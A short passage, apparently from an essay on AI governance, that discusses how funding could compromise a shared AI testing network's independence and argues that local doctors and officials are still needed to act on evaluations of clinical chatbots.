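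Funding could also compromise the network's independence. The Global Center on AI Governance names Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation among its research partners. That doesn't show that anyone has influenced its findings. Still, a shared testing team should publish who funds it and not let a company pay for tests of its own models.

A network could write evaluation methods, run computers, check automated judges and negotiate access for its members, but even a well-funded one would have no power to switch off a chatbot in a Malawian clinic. Each country would still need a few doctors who know how its patients speak, and an official who has promised in advance to act on the doctors' findings.
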